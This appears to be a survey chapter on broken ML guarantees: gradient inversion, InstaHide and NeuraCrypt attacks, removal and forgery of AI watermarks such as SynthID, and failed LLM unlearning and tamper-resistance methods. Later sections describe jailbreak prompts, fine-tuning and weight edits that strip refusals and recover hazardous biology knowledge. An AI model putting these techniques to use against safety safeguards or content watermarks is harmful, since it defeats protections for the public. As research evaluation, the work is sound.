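Some researchers have long suspected that the early demonstrations exaggerate the danger from an honest server. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) showed that some attacks depend on strong assumptions and are weaker without them. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues found the existing attacks impractical against a common type of training, but built one that worked. Du, Hu and colleagues reviewed the field in *SoK* (2024) and judged the threat to practical systems limited.

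*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this view. Its experiments gave an honest-but-curious server every advantage, including single-image batches, the correct label and many attempts. The server recovered at most a little colour from four of the five modern networks trained on full-size ImageNet photographs. It recovered a partly recognisable picture from the fifth, Swin-T, but only noise once the batch contained two images. It also failed against three object detectors when they were trained in the usual way.

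The attack's success depends heavily on normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network. During training, many networks rescale using the statistics of the current batch, which makes the gradient depend on the private image in a complicated way. If the client uses fixed statistics instead, the rescaling is just a multiplication and a shift. One version of ResNet-18, an older image network, resisted the attack when it used batch statistics, but the attack recovered the private images when it used fixed ones. According to Valadi and colleagues, attacks have improved mostly because researchers relaxed conditions such as the use of batch statistics.

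A failed reconstruction may only mean that the attacker searched badly. To check, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image, and compared each step with random steps of the same length. For the three detectors in training, the best of ten random steps brought the gradients closer to matching than the step towards the true image did about nine times out of ten. The gradients therefore gave a search starting from noise almost no guidance towards the true image.

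This evidence still comes from failed attacks, so it supports only an empirical defence. Valadi and colleagues tried only one target image in each setting and excluded attackers who have a generative model of similar images. They also warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they could break.

A result from April 2026 seems to point the other way. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a malicious server that recovered all 2,048 income records in a client's dataset within 11 rounds. The server sets every neuron in the first layer to measure the same combination of a record's features, but gives each neuron a different threshold. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of records that fall between their thresholds. The server narrows the gaps between thresholds until each contains one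 record, which it then recovers exactly by division.

The attack is new in that the server can tell when it has succeeded. After four rounds, an earlier method had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones that were blends of records, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart. Diana and colleagues randomly change the last layer's weights between rounds. This changes the proportions of any blend, while a gap containing a single record always gives a multiple of that record.

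| | Valadi and colleagues | Diana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Follows the protocol | Picks parameters that expose the data |
| Model | Mostly large image networks | Three fully connected layers |
| Data | Photographs | Mainly tables of numbers |
| Records in each update | One or two in most tests | 2,048 |
| Outcome | Little or nothing recovered in most cases | Every record recovered exactly |

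The two results are compatible, and the server's conduct explains most of the difference. A server that can rig the model can recover photographs, as the earlier method did with up to 1,024 ImageNet pictures from one batch. The type of model also matters. Diana and colleagues cite attacks by honest servers that exploit fully connected layers and work on batches of up to 200 records, as long as there are fewer records than input features. Their own attack needs clients that accept any model without checking it, and they leave open how well it works against privacy measures such as added noise.

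Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the shared weights might expose patients' information, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues regret that poorly understood risks may have contributed to this outcome. But they tested only images, and the providers' data were tables. With tables, the risk depends heavily on whether the providers can trust whoever runs the server.

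The belief that gradients are safe to share is best counted as partly broken. Attacks in 2019 and 2020 showed that it can fail with an honest server, but for many current image models nobody has shown that it fails.

### InstaHide

Another way to deal with leaky gradients is to disguise the data before training, so that a leak reveals only the disguised data. The best-known attempt was InstaHide, a 2020 method that blends two private images with several public ones in random proportions, then randomly flips the signs of the pixels, whose values run from −1 to 1. The model trains only on these encodings, with the labels blended in the same proportions, and every pass through the data uses new blends. The method was attractive because accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 90% and training took less than 5% more computation.

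InstaHide's designers conjectured that an attacker would have to work out which images were in a blend, and that this would take about N^(k−2) steps, where N is the number of public images and k the number of images in each blend. With ten million public images and k = 6, that is 10²⁸ steps. About four months after presenting the method, they published 5,000 encodings, 50 for each of 100 private images, and challenged anyone to recover the originals.

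Carlini and colleagues had a first solution the following week, in November 2020. Their main attack begins by removing the signs of the pixel values. InstaHide turns a pixel of 0.4 into 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, so an encoding reveals exactly as much as the absolute values would. The blog post *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) shows a photograph of a cat that is still obviously a cat after this treatment.

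The attackers then trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings contain the same private image, and used it to sort the 5,000 encodings into groups, one for each private image. Within a group, the private image stays the same while the other images in each blend vary, so the other images behave like noise. Solving the resulting equations gave a close copy of the private image. The attackers never had to identify the public images, so the estimate of 10²⁸ steps did not apply. The attack took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost less than $20 to rent.

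A second attack exploited a programming mistake. The challenge's software chose the signs with an ordinary random number generator, which had only 2³² possible starting points. The attackers tried them all for about $4 and undid every sign change. Carlini points out that this would have been impossible if the designers had published absolute values, which have no signs to recover.

InstaHide's designers replied within days that they had never intended it as "a mission-critical encryption like RSA", and that an attack needing hours on powerful hardware was not cost-effective. The cost argument is weak, since the attack cost $20. They also argued that InstaHide remained secure if users released fewer encodings of each image, and entirely secure with only one. However, Carlini and colleagues could usually reconstruct an image from a single encoding if they knew the set of public images. The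 designers also noted that in federated learning an attacker would see only gradients computed from the encodings. This point is fair, since the attacks needed the encodings themselves, but the designers' own challenge had released the encodings, and InstaHide was fully broken under those conditions.

In early December Bell Labs awarded InstaHide second place in its annual prize for solutions to major problems in information technology. Carlini called this "a grave error". He first criticised the designers for not withdrawing their entry, but two days later he added a correction saying that they had told the committee about the attack and it had made the award anyway. At the ceremony, the Bell Labs researcher who presented the prize admitted not understanding how InstaHide was secure, but said that "it works nonetheless".

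Carlini's main complaint was that the original paper never defined privacy, so nobody could have disproved its privacy claim until the challenge appeared. The paper's theorem established only that some collections of images would be hard to recover, and it did not cover ordinary photographs.

### NeuraCrypt

NeuraCrypt, published in 2021, passes each image through a neural network whose random weights serve as a secret key. The network cuts the image into patches, scrambles each one separately, adds a code for its position, and shuffles the patches. Unlike InstaHide, NeuraCrypt came with formal definitions of privacy. Its designers also set a challenge in which the attacker receives a set of chest X-rays and their encodings in random order and has to match them up. Guessing would produce about one correct match on average.

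In *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021), Carlini, Garg and colleagues correctly matched all 14,643 images to their encodings in under six hours on one machine. They first trained a network on other random encoders to judge whether a patch and an encoded patch belonged together. It was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining its judgments across patches gave a rough comparison of whole images, which was enough to match a few percent of them. They then found that the position codes left a trace in the encodings, which allowed them to undo the shuffling. This improved the matches, and better matches helped them undo the shuffling more accurately.

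With enough correct pairs, Carlini and colleagues could learn the secret network. It has about 30 million parameters, and each pair supplies around half a million known values, so 60 pairs are enough. An attacker with the network can also attack images that the owner encodes later. NeuraCrypt's designers had suggested adding layers to increase security, but the attack succeeded every time with 2, 7 and 15 layers. Carlini and colleagues also showed that the method did not meet its own privacy definitions, so this was another full break.

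### What no useful encoding can hide

The paper that broke InstaHide also proves that some leakage is unavoidable. Suppose a model trained on encoded data classifies ordinary data with at least 51% accuracy. Then, for any reasonably varied learning task, an attacker can choose two datasets with the same labels that differ in a single record, and guess from the encoding which one the owner used. The probability that the guess is right exceeds one half by an amount on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of records. That advantage is small, but cryptographers require a negligible one.

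A second theorem shows that an attacker has a much larger advantage against methods that encode images separately from their labels, as InstaHide does. A model can learn to separate cats from dogs only if their encodings still differ, and an attacker can use that difference too. If the encodings are good enough to answer many unrelated yes-or-no questions, the combined answers can distinguish most images, since twenty such questions have about a million possible combinations of answers. An attacker can therefore usually tell the encodings of two random images apart. The network that sorted the InstaHide encodings was doing something similar.

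The theorems concern telling encodings apart; reconstructing the images took separate work. They do not cover methods with secret keys, which the NeuraCrypt paper addresses. They also do not rule out encodings that allow a small, measured leak, such as those that add noise to achieve differential privacy, usually with some loss of accuracy.

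## Watermarks for AI-generated content

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a detector recognise text or pictures produced by a particular company's model. Its designers want the signal to survive in material that anyone can edit, which is nearly the opposite of the problem faced by the designers of InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, who tried to hide information in data that had to stay useful. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) expected regulators to be able to enforce this requirement from August 2026.

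### A secret list of words

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from many candidates, each with its own probability. The best-known text watermark, which *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) credits to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, makes some tokens more likely. A secret key and the previous token determine a random-looking list of favoured tokens, say half the vocabulary, and the model gives those tokens a little extra weight. The list changes at every step, so readers see no pattern.

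If the likely next words are evenly split between favoured words and the rest, multiplying the weight of the favoured ones by 7/3 raises their share from 50% to 70%. The extra weight changes nothing when only one word fits, as after "the United States of", so text with little freedom of wording carries a weak watermark.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists without running the model, and count how many of a text's n words were on the list when the writer chose them. Ordinary text scores about n/2 hits. The detector measures how far the number of hits, h, exceeds that:

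z = (h − n/2) / (√n / 2).

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance fluctuations. A 200-word text with 140 hits has 40 more than expected, and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would score that high.

If a paraphrase replaces half the words at random, a position keeps its 70% hit rate only when its word and the word before it both survive, which happens about a quarter of the time. Of the 200 positions, those 50 give 35 hits and the other 150 give 75 by chance. The total is 110 hits and z is about 1.4, a score that roughly one unmarked text in eleven would reach. The weakened mark can still be detected in a longer text. At the same overall hit rate of 55%, a text of 1,600 words would score 4, which unmarked text reaches about once in 30,000 tries.

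Goedecke argues that text will always be harder to protect than images, because a picture contains plenty of noise that nobody notices, while almost any change to a sentence is noticeable. *Anthropic Reveals What The Watermark Is And How It Can Be Defeated* (Montti, 2026) reports that when Anthropic explained its text watermark in August 2026, it also explained how people can defeat it. Removing a watermark by paraphrasing counts as breaking a guarantee only if the designer promised that the watermark would survive paraphrasing.

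Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, replaces the list with a tournament in which candidate words compete over several layers. *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang) proves that one of the watermark's detection scores, a simple average, becomes unreliable as the number of layers grows. The paper also describes an attack that exploits this weakness without access to the system's internals, and reports that it breaks the watermark completely.

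### Two places to put a mark in a picture

The simplest image watermarks add a faint pattern to a finished picture. Usually one neural network adds the pattern and another reads it. The method works on any picture, including an ordinary photograph, and a company can use it with any image generator.

Other designers add the mark before the image exists. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Tree-Ring, an early scheme of this type, hides a pattern of rings in the frequencies of the starting noise, which influences the whole composition. To check an image, the detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. Stable Signature uses a third method, retraining part of the generator so that everything it produces carries the mark.

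Many marks carry a message, such as a code for the user who made the picture. Researchers measure damage to the message by bit accuracy, the share of its ones and zeros that the detector reads correctly. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. Starting-noise marks survive everyday editing very well. In tests reported in *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gaussian Shading, a starting-noise scheme, kept 99.9% bit accuracy after JPEG compression, while HiDDeN, an older scheme that adds its mark after the picture is made, fell to 78%. Other schemes that add the mark afterwards did much better than HiDDeN, and RivaGAN kept 99%.

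### Removal, forgery and detection by outsiders

A designer may promise that a watermark is invisible, that nobody can remove it without spoiling the content, or that nobody can forge it on content the model didn't make. Each promise faces a different attack, and a scheme can keep one promise while breaking another. Attackers had defeated the promises about removal and forgery by 2023. The University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren't the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation* recounts how researchers there broke every type of image watermark they tried that year and also inserted fake marks.

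Forging a watermark may do more harm than removing one, because someone can add an AI company's watermark to a genuine photograph to get it dismissed as a fake. Zhu and colleagues re-ran a published forgery attack that needs only one watermarked picture to copy from, and several leading schemes accepted nearly all the forgeries.

*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in generators that build pictures token by token. Only the best-informed attackers could remove the watermark of one scheme, BitMark, but attackers who knew nothing about its settings could forge it. Rival schemes were harder to forge and easier to remove. BitMark is meant to help companies keep synthetic pictures out of their training data, so a photographer could forge the mark to keep real pictures out too.

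Such comparisons depend heavily on which attacks the researchers try. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) found that Gaussian Shading resists removal but not forgery. But Zhu and colleagues removed its watermark almost completely with a different attack.

An "invisible" watermark can mean one that people don't notice or one that software can't detect without the key. Companies usually promise the first. Google DeepMind (2024), for instance, said its watermarks for text and video do not affect quality. Hiding a watermark from software is much harder. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) trained an ordinary image classifier on 500 pictures from each of eight watermarking schemes, plus 500 unmarked pictures. The classifier correctly identified the scheme, or the absence of a watermark,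 for 95% of new pictures from the same collection and 88% from a different one. It was less accurate on unmarked pictures, and in the second collection it mistook about a third of them for marked ones. The study did not test the scheme by Gunn and colleagues, which comes with a proof that no efficient adversary can detect it.

### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without spoiling the content. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two tools, a quality oracle and a perturbation oracle. The quality oracle checks whether a text or picture is still a good response to the original prompt. The perturbation oracle makes small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) also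 describes both tools.

The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds, undoes it if not, and repeats. After many rounds, the result is close to a random choice from all good responses to the prompt, regardless of the starting point. A useful detector can flag only a small share f of such responses, because otherwise it would often flag good work that people had produced themselves. If the result is within a distance d of a truly random choice, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than d, the chance that the detector still flags it is at most f + d. If f is 1% and d is 2%, that limit is 3%. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works, so a more sophisticated design does not prevent the attack.

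The assumption that small changes can lead from any good response to most others may not always hold. Good pictures of one scene may fall into separate groups, with only bad pictures between them, and a watermark that depends on which group the picture came from would survive. A short factual answer may have few good alternatives, but that also leaves little room for a watermark.

The attacker must also be able to judge the output's quality. A student who asks for a proof in a subject he doesn't understand can't tell whether a change has ruined it. But he can ask another AI model, so this assumption is more likely to hold as models improve.

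A more practical limit is that the theorem only guarantees the attacker a good response to the same prompt, which may differ from the original. That is enough for a student who needs an essay to hand in, but not for someone who wants to pass off one particular picture as a photograph. The theorem also covers only the watermark's own detector. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* tested several removal methods and found that they consistently left traces that a separate detector could pick up. An attacker who wants to deny that a picture was ever marked has to avoid leaving those traces as well.

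None of this rules out weaker promises, for example that a mark will survive compression and cropping.

### Removal in practice

The NeurIPS 2024 conference held a competition to remove invisible image watermarks, with two tracks of 300 images each. The top three teams in each track removed the marks from at least 87% of the images. In one track, the teams knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used but not the settings, and in the other they knew neither. The winning entry, described in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025), left only 3.7% of images detectable in the first track and 4.3% in the second, so keeping the method secret gave the marks very little protection. The organisers also scored image quality, which kept teams from winning by ruining the images. But they let each team check its results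 up to five times a day on each track, which an attacker without a detector could not do.

UnMarker, a 2025 attack, was presented as able to remove any image watermark without knowledge of the scheme. Its designers reasoned that a robust watermark has to be encoded in how strongly an image varies at fine or coarse scales, so they built one attack for each. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (Iqbal, 2026) tested a defense that puts a fine-scale and a coarse-scale watermark in the same image. One of the two watermarks stayed readable after either attack alone. Applying both attacks in turn removed both watermarks but degraded the image more.

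Adding a second watermark to an image can also destroy the first. Bulychev and colleagues did this without access to any key or detector, using a classifier to identify the first watermark and a fixed rule to choose the second. They report that this suppressed the original signal in all eight schemes they tested. Their results on one of two image collections, with detectors set to give 1% false alarms, show how much the effect varied.

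| Original watermark | Pictures still detected | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 51% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 54% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | 22% | 59% |
| Tree-Ring | 28% | no message |
| ZoDiac | 46% | no message |
| WAM | 86% | 71% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 75% |

The last two rows look contradictory, but the z-score explains them. If a message has 100 bits, chance gives 50 correct with a standard deviation of 5, so 75 correct bits give a z of 5 and the detector has no doubt that a mark is there. The message itself is lost, because the error correction in schemes such as RoSteALS typically fails once accuracy drops below about 90%. The company could still tell that the picture was AI-made, but not who had made it. For RoSteALS and WAM this is therefore a partial break at most. (WAM is fragile in other ways, since compressing and rebuilding the picture with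 a neural network cut its detection rate to 1%.)

The new watermark was usually easy to read. When it used a different scheme from the original watermark, 99% of its bits were read correctly, so the last person to mark a picture could plausibly claim to own it.

### Claims of attack need checking too

MarkNull, the attack by Cao and colleagues, needs only the picture and a freely available diffusion model. They compared it with earlier attacks on 100 images per scheme, and UnMarker was far from universal. Across eight schemes that carry messages, average bit accuracy was 91.8% after UnMarker and 90.5% after plain random noise. UnMarker did work on HiDDeN, where accuracy fell to 64%, and it cut detection of Tree-Ring to 46%.

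Cao and colleagues used the settings published for each attack, which may suit some watermarks better than others. They were also promoting a rival attack, and researchers with a new attack have a motive to run old ones carelessly, just as designers have a motive to test their own defences weakly. Still, counting all eight schemes as broken because of UnMarker's claim would have been wrong for most of them, at least at those settings. Attacks that fail to replicate can therefore distort estimates of how often guarantees fail.

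MarkNull's headline figure also needs care, because it can understate how much of the watermarks survived. The attack reduced average bit accuracy to 53.1%, which its designers call close to guessing. But accuracy well below 50% means the message has been reversed rather than erased, and a defender can recover it by flipping every bit, as the designers themselves point out when discussing rival attacks on video. Two of their own image results, at 42% and 43%, are reversals of this kind. Flipping the bits wherever accuracy fell below 50% raises the average to about 57%. For one scheme, VINE, accuracy was still 65%, which would give a z-score of 3 in a 100-bit message. Messages are unreadable at these levels, but a detector might still pick up some of the marks.

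Zhu and colleagues used the same effect in a defence. Their detector flags a picture if the pattern in its starting noise is unusually close to either the secret pattern or its opposite. They also vary the pattern's position from picture to picture. They assume that the attacker doesn't know how their watermark works, so their results provide little evidence about adaptive attacks. Another defence, *PGID* (2026), restores marks after removal attacks and distinguishes forged marks from real ones.

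A single tool may be able to remove many kinds of watermark. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) reports a trained network that removed seven families of watermark with the same settings.

### SynthID

Google's SynthID is the most important watermark in practice. According to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026), Google said in spring 2026 that people had used its tools to make more than 100 billion images and videos. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images that May. The mark survives ordinary sharing. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how the watermark exposed a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of it and shared them on several platforms.

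In April 2026 a developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID image watermark and to be able to strip it from pictures or insert it into others. Weatherbed's article in The Verge, *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, answered "Kind of, but not really." According to AI Directory, the developer had studied about 200 images made with Gemini, Google's AI assistant. AI Directory also quotes Google's reply: "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." The developer conceded having only confused the decoder, without deleting the mark. Still, a mark that the decoder can't find doesn't help anyone checking the picture. The developer's claim did not settle how often the tool works, which matters more than whether the mark is deleted.

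Cao and colleagues ran a more systematic test, applying nine attacks to 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 and asking Gemini whether each result carried the watermark. Eight of the attacks, including MarkNull and UnMarker, succeeded on all 20 images, while one older attack never succeeded. A perfect score on 20 images is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, which would still be a serious weakness.

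Gemini's checks were not reliable, however. Lead Stories (2026) found in July that when users uploaded more files to a chat, Gemini kept repeating its result for the first one. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault. If Cao and colleagues checked each batch of images in a single chat before then, one successful removal could have looked like 20. Scores of 0% or 100% for every attack would fit that explanation, though they would also fit attacks that simply work. The test needs repeating with a new chat for each image.

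For now, SynthID is best counted as a probable partial break. Google called the watermark "robust", and it is robust against screenshots and compression. If Google also meant that the watermark resists deliberate removal, the best available evidence contradicts that claim.

The detector can also wrongly flag images as AI-generated. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in October that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. A negative result is also weak evidence that an image was made without AI, because many image generators don't use SynthID.

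Google opened the detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Fact-checkers need that access, but it also lets an attacker test each attempt at removal. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026), published the same month, presents a watermark with a proof of security against attackers who have such access. The proof can be consistent with *Watermarks in the Sand* only if it limits the attacker more tightly or if one of the older theorem's assumptions fails. The scheme is about two months old, so it is a censored case, and its survival so far is weak evidence that it is secure.

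## Machine unlearning and filtered training data

Unlearning methods are meant to remove information that a model has already learned, such as one person's records, a copyrighted novel or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers could retrain the model without that material, but for a large language model this usually costs too much.

By the strict standard, unlearning succeeds if nobody can distinguish the result from a model that never trained on the material. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, write this as

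M′(y | x) ≈ M_retrained(y | x) for every input x and output y in the training data,

where M′ is the unlearned model and M_retrained is one trained from the start on the remaining data. The formula compares only the two models' outputs. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a standard for the weights themselves. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the fact has really gone, the weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the right answer been 1949. A model can match the first standard on ordinary questions and fail the second, because the fact may still be in the weights with only the usual route to it blocked.

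### Exact and approximate methods

Exact methods meet the strict standard by construction. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) introduced the best-known one, SISA. The designer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the program saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. To delete a record, the designer goes back to the copy saved just before that record's slice was added and retrains from there without the record. With ten equal shards, this repeats at most about a tenth of the training.

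The guarantee holds because no part of the new system has trained on the deleted record. But *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that designers have to change the original training process to get this guarantee, so it isn't available for a model that already exists. Designers also have to know which records to delete, which is easy for one customer's file but hard for a skill that the model learned from thousands of web pages.

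Approximate methods adjust a finished model instead. The simplest, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the loss on the unwanted text. Used alone, it can ruin the whole model, so designers usually add a second term that preserves performance on other text.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss as two parts:

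L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here h(x) is the activation at one chosen layer when the model reads the text x, and h₀(x) is the activation at that layer in the original model. The designer collects texts to forget, such as papers on dangerous biology, and texts to retain, such as Wikipedia articles, then draws a random direction u and keeps it fixed. Training on the first part of the loss pushes the activations for every dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. The second part keeps the activations for harmless texts where they were, and α sets the balance between the two. When a question is about the forbidden subject, the later layers receive something close to noise and the model answers incorrectly.

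*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge. An early version of RMU, called CUT, used a direction computed by comparing prompts about novices and experts, whereas RMU uses a random one. CUT reduced one model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Before unlearning, an automated search found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, for a larger model in under 50 steps. After unlearning, that model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. Li, Pan and colleagues concluded that unlearned models would lack the dangerous knowledge even if jailbroken.

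The method's design was already a reason for doubt. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update only three layers, which leaves whatever the other layers store unchanged.

### Testing whether the knowledge has gone

Retraining a model on the forgotten facts and then testing it on them can't show whether unlearning removed them, because the retraining might have taught them afresh. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on 628, and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had removed those 157 facts, retraining on the others should not have brought them back.

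One study tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent. It then retrained the unlearned and original models in the same way and compared their accuracy on 157 facts. For facts learned in the original training, every method that kept the model useful left it with at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because models can also score by guessing. If guessing scored 25%, the original model 60%, and the unlearned model 53%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have only 80% of the original's margin over guessing. Even allowing for this, most of the knowledge had remained in the unlearned models.

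Two controls support this reading. In the first, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out of the retraining, not far above guessing. In the second, they stored the birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and unlearned only in the second half, so they knew the birthdays were still present but hidden. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

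The methods did better on facts that Deeb and Roger had added to a finished model by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). For two of the three methods, the ratio was below 35%, roughly what guessing would produce. Some published tests of unlearning use facts added in this way, so those tests may make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

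*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested a public RMU model whose score on the biology questions had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the harmless texts raised the score to 61.6%, recovering more than nine tenths of the loss. Those examples contained none of the missing knowledge, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. A second attack raised the score to 64.7% without changing the weights, by cancelling the disturbance in the activations while the model ran. A model that the team had only trained to refuse such questions recovered to 57.0% after fine-tuning on the same ten examples, so on this test RMU was no harder to undo than ordinary refusal training.

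Most of these attacks need access to the model's weights. Łucki and colleagues note that RMU's threat model covers only attackers who send prompts, so those attacks don't count as breaks. But prompts have also worked. Deeb and Roger cite a study from August 2024, five months after RMU appeared, in which people jailbroke RMU models with hand-written prompts, and Łucki and colleagues cite another that recovered moderate amounts of knowledge. RMU is therefore best counted as partly broken within its threat model.

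Automated prompt searches have since recovered more knowledge from models treated with other unlearning methods. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering correct answers to up to 93% of a sample of the biology questions. That figure probably overstates how much knowledge survived. The search could try thousands of prompts on each four-option question and was given the correct answer, so some of its successes may be guesses.

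### Knowledge that returns when the model is compressed

Unlearned knowledge can also come back without an attacker. People who run models on modest hardware often quantize them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness. The unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight.

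Quantization rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ. With N bits,

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to a multiple of 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is 0.00625, so the two values round to different numbers.

Designers commonly make changes this small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that standard unlearning benchmarks set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, at 10⁻⁵ or below, at most about a thirtieth of the rate used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In their tests, larger changes confined to the most relevant parts of the model reduced the problem, but the results depended heavily on the settings. Since compression is part of ordinary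 use, any promise that a published model has forgotten something needs to cover compressed versions too.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys work up to mid-2026 and concludes that no family of approximate unlearning methods it reviews meets the strict standard.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some designers accept that attackers will fine-tune a published model, so they try to make the fine-tuning fail. *Representation Noising* (2024), by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, describes RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. The title of one version of the paper included the phrase "effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning". Deeb and Roger applied their retraining test to a model supplied by RepNoise's designers, trying many training settings. Retraining that model recovered as much as fine-tuning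 the unprotected original did, which is a full break.

TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, resembles the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used for images. At each step, the training program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the current model for several steps, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would be less effective. The designers tested the biology version against 26 attackers with different settings, and it withstood many of them. They reported that it was weaker against some attacks, including fine-tuning methods that change only a small number of weights. They excluded jailbreak prompts from the threat model.

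In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) re-tested TAR and SEAM. SEAM is a 2025 method designed to make a model generally worse if anyone fine-tunes it for harm. They reasoned that the original model already contains a good deal of harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to disable its refusals. Their main attack makes a small direct edit to the weights, without fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter model answered harmfully, before and after the edit.

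| Set of requests | No safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, though its figures are less certain. Kuo and colleagues trained both safeguards themselves, and before any attack their TAR model gave harmful answers more often on HarmBench than the unprotected model. Elsewhere the paper gives TAR's HarmBench result as 77% instead of 33%, for what it describes as the same attack.

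TAR's designers limited their threat model to fine-tuning. But an attacker who can fine-tune a model can also make an edit that takes less effort, so the edit falls within the threat model. Kuo and colleagues add that earlier researchers had already bypassed such safeguards with trivial changes to the fine-tuning. TAR is best counted as partially broken and SEAM as almost fully broken.

### A 2026 method that claims to resist relearning

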